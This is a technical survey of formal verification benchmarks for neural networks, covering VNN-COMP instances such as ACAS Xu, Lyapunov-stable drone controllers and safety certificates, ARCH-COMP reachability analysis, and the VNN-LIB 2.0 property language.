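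The combined network takes the requested distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The picture becomes a set of intermediate values inside the network, and the property's output constraint applies only to the estimated distance. The requested distance may vary within a small range, and the estimated distance must lie in a slightly larger range with the same centre.

With these fixed ranges, the estimate can differ from the request by more than half the width of its allowed range. Suppose the request lies between d − r and d + r and the estimate must lie between d − s and d + s. The property then allows a request of d − r with an estimate of d + s, a difference of r + s. A skip connection like the one in LinearizeNN could have bounded the difference directly.

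A more serious problem is that the discriminator may be wrong. The property compares the discriminator's estimate with the requested distance, but a user of the generator cares about the distance shown in the picture. Suppose the request is 20 metres, the generator draws the vehicle at 15, and the discriminator estimates 20. The property holds although the picture is wrong. Such matching errors are quite possible, since the generator was trained to produce pictures that the discriminator accepted. The discriminator can also misjudge a correct picture, which produces a counterexample that doesn't reflect an error in the generator.

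A person can check a counterexample by running the generator alone on that input and looking at where the vehicle is in the resulting picture. Proofs can't be checked this way, because each covers infinitely many pictures. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. SobolBox reported nine as unsat, and the organisers marked two of its answers on this benchmark as incorrect.

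### Monotonicity and the doubled network

Monotonicity is a statement about pairs of inputs. In the definition that Lin and colleagues use, a network f is monotonically increasing on a set X if:

*For all x and x′ in X: if x_i ≥ x′_i for every i, then f(x) ≥ f(x′).*

A counterexample is therefore a pair of inputs, but a version 1.0 query describes a single input to a single network. For NN4Sys, the proposers place two copies of the network side by side in one file and call the result a dual-model. Its input is twice as long, and a splitting operation sends the first half to one copy and the second half to the other. A last layer subtracts the second copy's output from the first's. If the first half should never score higher than the second, the property is that this difference is at most 0.

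The file still has to encode the ordering between the two inputs. Lin and colleagues give an example with two database queries that differ only in the year, one before 2015 and the other after it. The estimated number of rows for the first must not exceed the estimate for the second. The fixed dividing point gives each year its own range, so no condition has to involve both years. However, the proof doesn't cover two years on the same side of 2015. The two queries must also agree in everything else, which separate ranges can enforce only if each of the other inputs has a single fixed value.

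A different arrangement of layers would avoid both restrictions. The network could take an input x and an increase d, where d is never negative, and compute f(x + d) − f(x). Inputs that should be equal in both copies get an increase of 0. Every ordered pair can then be written as some x and some d, and the file needs only a range for each. A loan-scoring network could be checked this way for all applicants in an input region at once, with a positive d for income only. In version 2.0, an author can instead declare two networks and state the ordering in the file, as a later section explains.

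Doubling the network makes verification harder, because it squares the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the slowdown was much smaller than that. α,β-CROWN took about 35% to 47% longer on monotonicity than on ranges for the three video-streaming networks. On the smaller network for row counts, the average time rose from 12.3 to 35.1 seconds, but on the larger one it fell from 150.0 to 125.5 seconds. For networks that control how fast a computer sends data over the internet, the measured times show no consistent difference between the two properties, although the researchers describe monotonicity as the harder one.

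Proving monotonicity might still save work overall. For a learned index, Lin and colleagues suggest combining it with error bounds at the existing keys, which would replace much of the long list of interval pairs. The reason is simple. If f is increasing and correct to within e positions at kᵢ and kᵢ₊₁, then for any key k between them:

*i − e ≤ f(kᵢ) ≤ f(k) ≤ f(kᵢ₊₁) ≤ i + 1 + e*

The error at an existing key is easy to check by running the network once, so only monotonicity would need a proof over a continuous range.

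The same collection also has properties about time, such as the requirement that a sender eventually raise its rate if conditions stay good. The encoding for these properties connects k copies of the network in a row and feeds each copy's output into the next, along with new readings. The resulting network covers exactly k steps, so "eventually" becomes "after k steps". The competition does not use these instances.

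### What the extra layers cost

All these constructions use the same method. If a property can be written as h(x, f(x)) ≤ 0, a benchmark author can add layers to the network that compute h and then bound their output. The function h can be a linear formula, a physical equation or another trained network, as long as ONNX has the operations and verifiers can bound them. The competition could hardly have covered electricity grids or image generators without this method. The controller benchmarks in the next section also use it, with a model of the controlled system inside the network.

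The drawback is that the verified file differs from the deployed one, which matters much more in some benchmarks than in others. In LinearizeNN, the extended network g contains the original network f unchanged, so a proof about g is also a proof about f, provided that the proposers assembled the file correctly. In NN4Sys, the proposers retrained the learned index with a different structure, so the same reasoning does not apply.

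Assembling the extended network can introduce errors that are hard to notice from the property file. A LinearizeNN file contains ranges for the inputs and two limits for the output, while the matrix A and the constant b are among the weights in the ONNX file. If b had the wrong sign, a verifier could correctly prove a statement that nobody intended. The competition's checks would not catch the mistake, because the organisers test a counterexample by running the same extended network and would therefore confirm a counterexample to the wrong property.

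A linear constraint is easy to check independently. The difference between the extended network and the original should be −A x − b, so with four inputs, five suitably chosen test points determine A and b. For ml4acopf, an engineer would have to compare the built-in equations with a separate power-flow program on many cases, and agreement on those cases would not prove the equations correct.

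## Safety and stability of neural network controllers

ACAS Xu is a next-generation collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. The benchmark uses these networks, which Katz and colleagues describe as an early prototype.

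Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the developers rounded to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

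Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for neural networks and wrote ten properties to prove instead.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second (66 km/h), while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second (1,256 km/h) or more. This does not guarantee that the network advises "clear of conflict", because another advisory could score lower.

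Property 3 forbids an advisory in a near head-on encounter:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away (457 to 549 metres).
- It lies within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flies almost exactly towards one's own aircraft.
- One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second (1,075 km/h) and the intruder's is at least 960 (1,053 km/h).

In every such situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

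At these speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move one's own aircraft only about seven metres sideways in that time. Property 3 therefore rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but proving it does not show that the system avoids collisions, which depends on the advice given much earlier and on how the aircraft respond.

### From ten days to a few seconds

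In 2017, general-purpose solvers could barely handle these networks. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and the optimisation program Gurobi eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours. Gurobi answered three, two of the SMT solvers answered two each, and the other two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairing the inconsistency. It split a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs had failed. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

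The ten properties took much longer to check. Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of property and network. Five timed out, and the other 166 took about ten days of running time in total.

The competition has 186 instances because it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues had left some networks out. In 2026 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. CORA solved 184, and the minimal tool SuperSimple solved 92.

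Ladner and colleagues list the results instance by instance without naming the properties, but the order of the list makes them easy to match. In the blocks of 45 that would belong to properties 3 and 4, the only failures fall on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded. Read in this order, the results are:

| Property | Requirement | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 45 hold |
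| 2 | Same encounter: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 1 holds, 35 fail | 6 hold, 39 fail |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 hold | 42 hold, 3 fail |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: no "clear of conflict" | 42 hold | 42 hold, 3 fail |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | holds | holds |
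| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | holds | holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | fails |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | fails | fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | holds | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | holds | holds |

The last six properties each concern a single network, so their running times are easy to compare:

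| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | 50.1 hours | 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | timeout | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| 9 | 27.7 hours | 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 seconds |

Vibecheck had a graphics processor, but this explains only part of the change, since nnenum proved property 6 in 36 seconds on CPUs.

The two sets of results disagree on one instance of property 2. Katz and colleagues found that one of the 36 networks they tested satisfies the property. In the 2026 results, two of them do, and at least five tools proved each one. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged did not guarantee soundness, so its extra counterexample may have come from rounding. The competition's files may also differ slightly from the originals.

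### What a failed property means for an aircraft

Although a quarter of the instances fail, none of the failures shows the system steering towards another aircraft.

Most of them (39 of 47) concern property 2. The intruder is far away and slow, yet the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst score, so the aircraft may turn unnecessarily. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning. They considered the property stricter than the system required.

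That explanation covers only 34 of the 39 failures. The other five come from networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", so a bias towards repeating it should favour the right answer. Katz and colleagues never tested property 2 on these networks, and an engineer would have to examine the counterexamples to find out what went wrong.

The six failures of properties 3 and 4 are probably harmless. They occur in networks for aircraft that will remain vertically separated for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds and were not in conflict before. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory when an intruder is 500 metres ahead but at a different height. The failures of properties 7 and 8 also involve large vertical separation, and at least the failure of property 7 means an unnecessary strong turn.

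Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by a single network. As an encounter develops, the time to loss of vertical separation falls and the previous advisory changes, so the system switches between networks. None of the 186 instances covers such a sequence of decisions.

### Stability as a quantity that must keep falling

One way to verify a sequence of decisions is to prove a property of each step that, applied repeatedly, guarantees how the system behaves from then on. Proofs of Lyapunov stability work this way. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li et al., 2024) describes the version on which the LSNC-ReLU benchmark is based, where the controller is meant to bring a small drone to rest at a target.

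Write x for the state of the system, such as its position and speed, u(x) for the controller's output, and f for the physics. One time step later the state is:

*x′ = f(x, u(x))*

The target x\* is an equilibrium, which means that a system at x\* stays there. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like an amount of energy. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. The property has a box B of states, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1:

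*For every x in B with V(x) < ρ: V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and x′ is in B.*

If the system starts in B with V below ρ, then after one step V is smaller and the state is still in B, so the condition applies again at every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps. The states in B with V below ρ therefore form a region of attraction, from which the system always approaches the target. The verifier only has to check one step from every state in this region.

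A system whose state is a single number, x, shows what can go wrong. Without control, x grows by half in each step. When x is positive, the controller subtracts x or 1, whichever is smaller, and negative states behave symmetrically. The next state is therefore 1.5x − x = 0.5x for x between 0 and 1, and 1.5x − 1 for x above 1. From 1.5, the system moves to 1.25, 0.875 and 0.4375, and on towards 0. From 2.2, it moves to 2.3 and then 2.45, because x grows by more than 1 in each step and the controller can subtract at most 1.

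With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition for x > 1 is 1.5x − 1 ≤ 0.9x, which holds up to x = 5/3, so the proof works for ρ = 1.6. At x = 1.7 the next state is 1.55, slightly more than the permitted 1.53, so 1.7 is a counterexample. The system still reaches the target from 1.7, as it does from every starting point below 2. A counterexample therefore means that this V does not prove stability at this rate, but the controller may still be stable.

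The opposite mistake is to have V above ρ almost everywhere, so that the region is almost empty and the property holds trivially. Shi and colleagues therefore add a training term that rewards a large region and report the region's size along with verification time.

To give the property to a verifier, they combine its conditions into a single number:

*g(x) = the smaller of ρ − V(x) and max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ) V(x)) + d(x′)*

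Here d(x′) measures how far the next state lies outside B, and is 0 if that state is inside B. The number g(x) is positive only if x is in the region and either V falls too slowly or the next state leaves B. The property is that g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in B.

The controller and V are both networks, and Shi and colleagues train them together. Earlier researchers trained on counterexamples they found, which removed those violations but left networks that were slow to verify. Shi and colleagues instead train on guaranteed upper bounds on g over small boxes of states, and split any box whose bound is still positive. For a drone moving in a vertical plane whose controller receives its full state, their method cut the verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the region 16 times larger. When the controller received only partial measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours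 and the region became 164 times larger.

### The rings of LSNC-ReLU

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses this training method for such a drone. Its 80 properties cover ring-shaped sets of states, which the proposers generated at random:

*c₁ < V(x) < c₂*

With V(x) = |x|, the ring from 0.5 to 1 would be the states from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. In the drone's six dimensions, the ring is a shell around the target. Leaving out the centre makes the proof easier, because V(x) and V(x′) both approach 0 there and bounds that are even slightly loose cannot show that one is smaller than the other.

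A proof for one ring shows that V falls in the next step from any state in that ring. To prove stability down to the inner edge of the smallest ring, the rings would have to cover every level from there up to ρ. The benchmark's rings are random and may leave gaps, so its proofs together may not show that the drone is stable. Even without gaps, the drone could enter the unchecked centre and leave it again.

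α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, under an average limit of about 27 seconds. No other tool proved any. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT eight. The network has only 275 parameters, but the verifier must cover a large part of the drone's state space instead of a small neighbourhood around one input.

α,β-CROWN had an advantage here. Its team proposed the benchmark, and the training method computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the same software library that α,β-CROWN uses, so the networks suit this verifier especially well. Vibecheck's equal result shows that an independently written tool can also prove these properties.

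### Certificates that a system stays safe

A system can be safe without settling at a target. A delivery robot that circles a warehouse all day only has to avoid the shelves. For such cases, researchers use a safety certificate, a function h that marks a state as safe if h(x) ≤ 0. The cersyve benchmark contains certificates in the form of neural networks and has two requirements:

- *Constraint satisfaction:* every state that the certificate marks as safe meets the actual safety constraint.
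- *Forward invariance:* if the certificate marks a state as safe, it also marks the next state as safe.

Forward invariance and constraint satisfaction together imply safety for all time. If the system starts in a marked state, forward invariance keeps it in the marked set at every later step, and constraint satisfaction ensures that none of these states breaks the constraint.

The safe set usually has to be smaller than the set of states that meet the constraint at the moment. Take a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and must not hit a wall. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. A car 30 metres from the wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The certificate should therefore require the distance to be at least the stopping distance:

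*h = v²/10 − distance ≤ 0*

When the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, h is −10. After a second of braking, the car has travelled 17.5 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. It is 32.5 metres from the wall and needs 22.5 metres to stop, so h is still −10 and the state is still safe.

In cersyve, the verifier checks both requirements over the entire bounded state space of a control task. The argument works only if no marked state leads outside these bounds, because the verifier has not checked the certificate there. Shi and colleagues include this requirement explicitly in their Lyapunov condition.

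The competition ran 12 cersyve instances, of which six hold and six fail. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12, and PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six instances that hold. The proposers supply a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one for each task. The even split is consistent with the pre-trained certificates failing and the fine-tuned ones holding, but the results do not identify which instances use which certificate.

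As with a Lyapunov function, a counterexample may reveal a fault in the certificate rather than in the controller. If h marks too many states as safe, forward invariance can fail even though the controller keeps the system safe for every initial state that will occur in practice.

### Equations, or a network that imitates them

The next state x′ depends on physics, so the networks in both benchmarks include a model of the system as well as its controller. The dynamics are linear in some cersyve tasks and nonlinear in others.

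Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, so a proof holds for those equations. LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them, so a proof holds only for that approximation. If the real drone moves differently from what the network predicts, V may rise where it was proved to fall.

A bound on the error would allow part of the proof to carry over. Suppose the predicted next state is always within δ of the true one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the true next state satisfies:

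*V(true x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + Lδ*

V is still certain to fall wherever V(x) is greater than Lδ/κ, which is 0.5 when L = 1, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The proof would guarantee that the system gets close to the target, but not that it settles there. The predicted state would also have to stay at least δ inside the box. The benchmark's description gives no bound on the approximation error, so its proofs establish nothing definite about a drone that follows the original equations or one flying in wind.

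### Following a controller and its plant through time

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, analyses controllers together with the physical systems they control, called plants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the eighth edition of this contest, part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, and calls it complementary to VNN-COMP. VNN-COMP checks networks in isolation ("open loop"), while ARCH-COMP lets the controller's output act on the plant and feeds the resulting state back to the controller ("closed loop"). ARCH-COMP does not rank its entrants.

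Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CORA also competes in VNN-COMP, and CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN. The 12 benchmarks include pendulums, a quadrotor, an aeroplane, a docking spacecraft and a cruise-control system. The tools look for an answer by reachability analysis:

1. Start with the set of all permitted initial states.
2. Bound the outputs that the network could produce for any state in the set.
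3. Use the plant's differential equations to enclose every state the system could reach before the controller acts again.
4. Repeat from the new set until the time limit of the property.

If no enclosing set touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for the period analysed. This method needs no Lyapunov function or certificate, and for a continuous-time plant it also covers the moments between control steps. However, the proof usually applies only to the period analysed, which is between 0.4 and 40 seconds in these benchmarks, whereas a proof of forward invariance has no time limit.

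#### A descending aircraft

The VerticalCAS benchmark is related to ACAS Xu and gives climb and descent advice. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and the analysis switches between them every second, unlike in the ACAS Xu instances. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft receiving the advice, which is descending towards it. The property requires a height difference of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds.

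An advisory gives the pilot a choice of accelerations, such as 1/4 g, 7/24 g or 1/3 g for an order to climb. To simplify the problem, the tools always used either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Least helpful acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
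| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agrees on the four it analysed, which use the middle acceleration. Each case took less than half a second.

A short calculation reproduces these verdicts. If the aircraft descends at s feet per second and immediately begins to accelerate upwards at a, the smallest initial gap becomes, after k seconds:

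*gap = 129 − s k + a k²/2*

Gravity is 32.2 feet per second squared. For s = 22.5, safety depends on how strongly the pilot responds. With the middle acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the gap is at least 102.8 feet at every whole second. With the weakest permitted climb acceleration, 8.05, it shrinks to 97.7 feet after three seconds.

For s = 25.5, even the strongest permitted acceleration, 10.7, leaves a gap of only 99.5 feet after two seconds. No network's advice could satisfy the property for every starting height, so the violation doesn't show a fault in the controller. The violation is also not yet a near-collision, which the benchmark defines as also requiring the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, and the property covers only the first ten seconds.

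#### Timing, growth and size

The verdict can also depend on how the model treats time. In most of these benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analyses a slightly different system. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the single pendulum enters its safe range within half a second and stays there for the rest of the first second. immrax found that, with the same network acting continuously, a pendulum starting from one corner of the initial set has not entered the range by half a second.

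Another difficulty is that the enclosing sets grow, because each step adds some overestimation and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Tools can counter this by splitting the initial set and following each piece separately. To prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays near it, CROWN-Reach followed 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set a hundredth as wide in each varying dimension.

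Training can help here, as it did for Lyapunov functions. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second safe.

No tool has solved the spacecraft benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the docking target. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but CORA's enclosing set grows too large to prove this before the 40 seconds end. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of initial speeds.

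The ARCH-COMP controllers have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, far fewer than the largest image classifiers in VNN-COMP have. They also have no shared property format, and participants receive the specifications as plain text and the plants as ordinary program code. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard like VNN-LIB would make it easier for new tools to enter.

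## What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds and what it still cannot express

A version 1.0 property file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, so benchmark authors have built skip connections, power-flow equations and second copies of networks into ONNX files. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which Daggitt announced in December 2025, lets them declare several networks in the property file and state how the networks are connected, without changing the deployed network. Roy and colleagues define the grammar, type system and semantics of the new query language.

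### Declaring a network

A version 2.0 file opens with a line that gives the version of the format. One or more network declarations follow, and then the assertions. For the classifier with two inputs and two outputs used earlier, the declaration is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
```

Whoever writes the specification chooses the names `f`, `X` and `Y`. `real` is the number type, and `[2]` is the shape, here a list of two numbers. Assertions refer to single elements by their position, counting from zero, so `X[1]` is the second input. A colour image might have the shape `[1,3,32,32]`, and `X[0,2,5,7]` would then be the value in the third colour channel at row 5 and column 7. Version 1.0 left some doubt about the order in which pixels are numbered, and this notation removes it.

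The declaration does not mention an ONNX file. The user connects the two when starting the verifier, which matches inputs and outputs by their order, so the names in the property file need not match those in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues wanted properties to keep working when someone exports a network again and the export tool renames its parts. But if a new export swapped two inputs with the same shape and number type, the type checker would not notice, and the conditions on each input would apply to the other.

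A network may have several inputs and outputs. In one example from the paper, a network takes a photograph and ten numbers of metadata, and returns a bounding box and 1,000 class scores. An author can also give names to values inside the network:

```
(declare-hidden Z real [128] "relu_3")
```

The text in quotation marks is the name the ONNX file uses for this value. Roy and colleagues suggest such variables for properties of attention mechanisms, or of the codes that an encoder passes to a decoder. Hidden variables depend on the names in the ONNX file, so exporting the network again can break them. They also take only values that some input produces. An author would have to split the network into two files to specify how the later layers should handle an arbitrary hidden value.

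VNN-LIB 2.0 files are still long because each assertion still handles one element at a time. In Cordeiro and colleagues' example, an image network with 792 inputs and ten classes, the declarations shrink from 802 lines to three. The 1,584 input bounds remain, so the file goes from 2,387 lines to about 1,590.

### A query about two copies of a network

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input, while global robustness concerns every pair of inputs that lie close together, so a counterexample to global robustness is a pair. The simplest version of global robustness would require any two inputs within 0.1 of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier can satisfy that over a whole input square, because inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more practical version, confidence-based robustness, which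 permits changes of class only near the boundary.

For the two-input classifier, such a property could be: if one class leads by at least 0.25 at some input, that class also wins at every input within 0.1 of it. Below the version line, the complete query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
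  (declare-output W real [2]))

; both inputs lie in the unit square
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= V[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= V[1] 0.0) (<= V[1] 1.0)))

; they differ by at most 0.1 in each position
(assert (and (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.1) (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[1] V[1]) 0.1) (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.1)))

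; forbidden: a clear lead at X, but not a win at V
(assert (or
  (and (>= (- Y[0] Y[1]) 0.25) (>= W[1] W[0]))
  (and (>= (- Y[1] Y[0]) 0.25) (>= W[0] W[1]))))
```

The margin of class 0 over class 1 in this network is x1 − x2 + 0.1 everywhere. If x1 and x2 each move by at most 0.1, the margin changes by at most 0.2, so a margin of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05 at worst. The query is therefore unsat and the property holds. If the required margin were 0.15, the query would be sat, because the input (0.5, 0.45) has a margin of 0.15 and (0.4, 0.55), which is within 0.1 of it, has a margin of −0.05.

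A verifier that bounded the two copies separately would not find this proof, because it depends on how the two margins vary together. In both copies, the score of class 0 ranges from 0.1 to 1.1 over the whole square, and the score of class 1 ranges from 0 to 1. Those ranges allow a clear lead at X and a loss at V.

The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations stand for the same ONNX file, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both keywords require the declared shapes to match, and `equal-to` also requires the number types to match. A declaration may refer only to a network whose own declaration uses neither keyword, which prevents circular references.

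Other comparisons need only different assertions. Suppose the two inputs were an applicant's income and debt, and the first output a credit score. These three lines, together with ranges for the inputs, describe a violation of monotonicity:

```
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

They specify two applicants with equal debts, where the second earns at least as much as the first but gets a lower score. The incomes can lie anywhere in their range, whereas the NN4Sys files had to keep the two values being compared on opposite sides of a fixed dividing point.

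### Moving the extra layers out of the network

The grammar explicitly allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, and one assertion may contain both inputs and outputs. For the earlier example of a ReLU that must stay within 0.3 of the line 0.5x + 0.25, the author can write the forbidden outputs directly, without a skip connection:

```
(assert (or
  (<= Y[0] (- (* 0.5 X[0]) 0.05))
  (>= Y[0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) 0.55))))
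```

Several benchmarks could be restated similarly. The right-hand column of the table follows from the grammar and does not describe files that exist.

| Benchmark | Built into the network file | Possible form in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | skip connection and linear layer | inequality that contains both X and Y |
| NN4Sys (monotonicity) | two copies and a subtraction | two declarations with `equal-to` |
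| cGAN | generator joined to discriminator | two networks, with equalities between the generated pixels and the discriminator's inputs |
| LSNC-ReLU | controller, model of the drone and Lyapunov function | one network for each, with the Lyapunov function declared twice |
| ml4acopf | power-flow equations | products in the property file, sines and cosines in a small separate network |

All five benchmarks also come in version 1.0, so their network files presumably still contain the extra layers.

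Separate files are closer to what engineers deploy, but they can make verification harder. In the merged cGAN file, bounds pass directly from the generator to the discriminator. With two declarations, the discriminator's input is a separate variable, tied to the generated picture by one equality per colour value, or 3,072 equalities for a 32-by-32-pixel picture. A verifier has to detect that these equalities connect the networks in sequence. If it bounded the discriminator over every possible picture before applying the equalities, its bounds would be far too loose.

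### What a query means

The semantics that version 1.0 lacked fits in one formula. Write M for the networks that the user supplies, X for a choice of values for all declared inputs, and a₁ to aₙ for the assertions. Then:

*query(M) = there exists X such that a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ are all true for X and M.*

Evaluating an assertion means taking the values of the input variables from X, running the networks in M on them, and using the results as the values of the hidden and output variables. Because the formula is existential, a file must still describe the violation, as in version 1.0.

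The formula relies on "run the networks", and ONNX has no formal definition of what running a network means. Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a network theory, a list of everything VNN-LIB needs from a network format:

- the number types, such as float32, and the set of values that each type contains;
- the arrays and networks that the format can represent, with their shapes and types;
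- a way to refer to each value that a network computes;
- for each such value, the mathematical function from the network's inputs to it;
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic for each number type.

VNN-LIB 2.0 takes these items as given and builds its own rules on them. If a new ONNX release adds a floating-point type, somebody has to update the network theory, but VNN-LIB stays the same. In principle, the same query language could work with PyTorch files.

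The verifier reads the version of ONNX's operator set (opset) from the network file. If a query involves networks with different opset versions, the verifier should report an error, although the developers are discussing how to relax this rule. For now, a company comparing an old network with its replacement might have to convert one of them first, and would then be verifying a file it does not deploy.

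This approach makes VNN-LIB precise but leaves the meaning of ONNX operations unsettled. Two verifiers could follow every rule of version 2.0 and still disagree about the output of a loosely documented ONNX operation, because each would use its own network theory. An ONNX working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

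The developers also wrote the standard in Agda, a programming language that checks mathematical definitions and proofs, and published the code as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). The Agda version shows that the definitions are consistent with each other. Researchers can build on it to prove that a particular verifier follows those definitions, but it does not prove this by itself.

### Number types

Each declared variable has a number type. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, and so must the terms of a sum. The standard does not convert between types, even where that would be safe, such as from float16 to float32.

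This rule limits one intended use of `isomorphic-to`. Roy and colleagues offer it for comparing a network with a quantised version, which stores numbers with fewer bits, and they allow the two declarations to have different number types. But if one network returns float32 numbers and the other returns 8-bit integers, no assertion can compare their outputs or require their inputs to be equal. The problem does not arise if the quantised network still takes and returns float32 numbers. Otherwise, the user can add a conversion layer, which changes the network file, or use the type `real`.

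The `real` type lets the verifier treat the networks as functions on exact real numbers, although computers run them with rounding. All variables in the query must then have this type, whatever types the ONNX files use. Many verifiers already do this calculation in real numbers, and Roy and colleagues preferred to make it an explicit choice rather than declare these tools non-compliant. A proof for a `real` query may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, as the next section explains.

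### What the grammar rules out

Some omissions from the grammar are inconvenient but have workarounds. The grammar has no "not", but every comparison has an opposite, so an author can write `<` instead of "not `>=`". They can write "if A then B" as "not A, or B", negating A in the same way. If a condition contains a division, they can usually multiply both sides by the divisor, with separate cases for positive and negative divisors.

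The more serious limits come from the formula, which has a single "there exists" at the front that covers all inputs. Roy and colleagues do not list these limits, but they follow from the grammar and the semantics.

#### Alternating "for every" and "there is"

A query cannot express the claim that, for every requested distance, some setting of the cGAN generator's other four inputs produces a correct picture. A counterexample would be a distance for which every setting fails. A query can search for a distance and a setting together, but it cannot require that every setting fail. The same problem arises with the claim that every state of a system has some steering angle that keeps it safe.

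If there are finitely many options, copies of the network can replace the missing quantifier. To check that "in every state, at least one of five manoeuvres is safe", the user declares five copies, gives them all the same state, fixes a different manoeuvre in each, and asks the verifier for a state in which all five are unsafe.

Copies can also express the stricter YOLO rule, under which the same box must find the object in every allowed image. A query could declare 845 copies, one per box, each with its own image, and require box k to fail on image k. Running 845 ordinary queries, one per box, would be simpler. The rule holds if at least one of them is unsat.

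#### Probabilities and quantities

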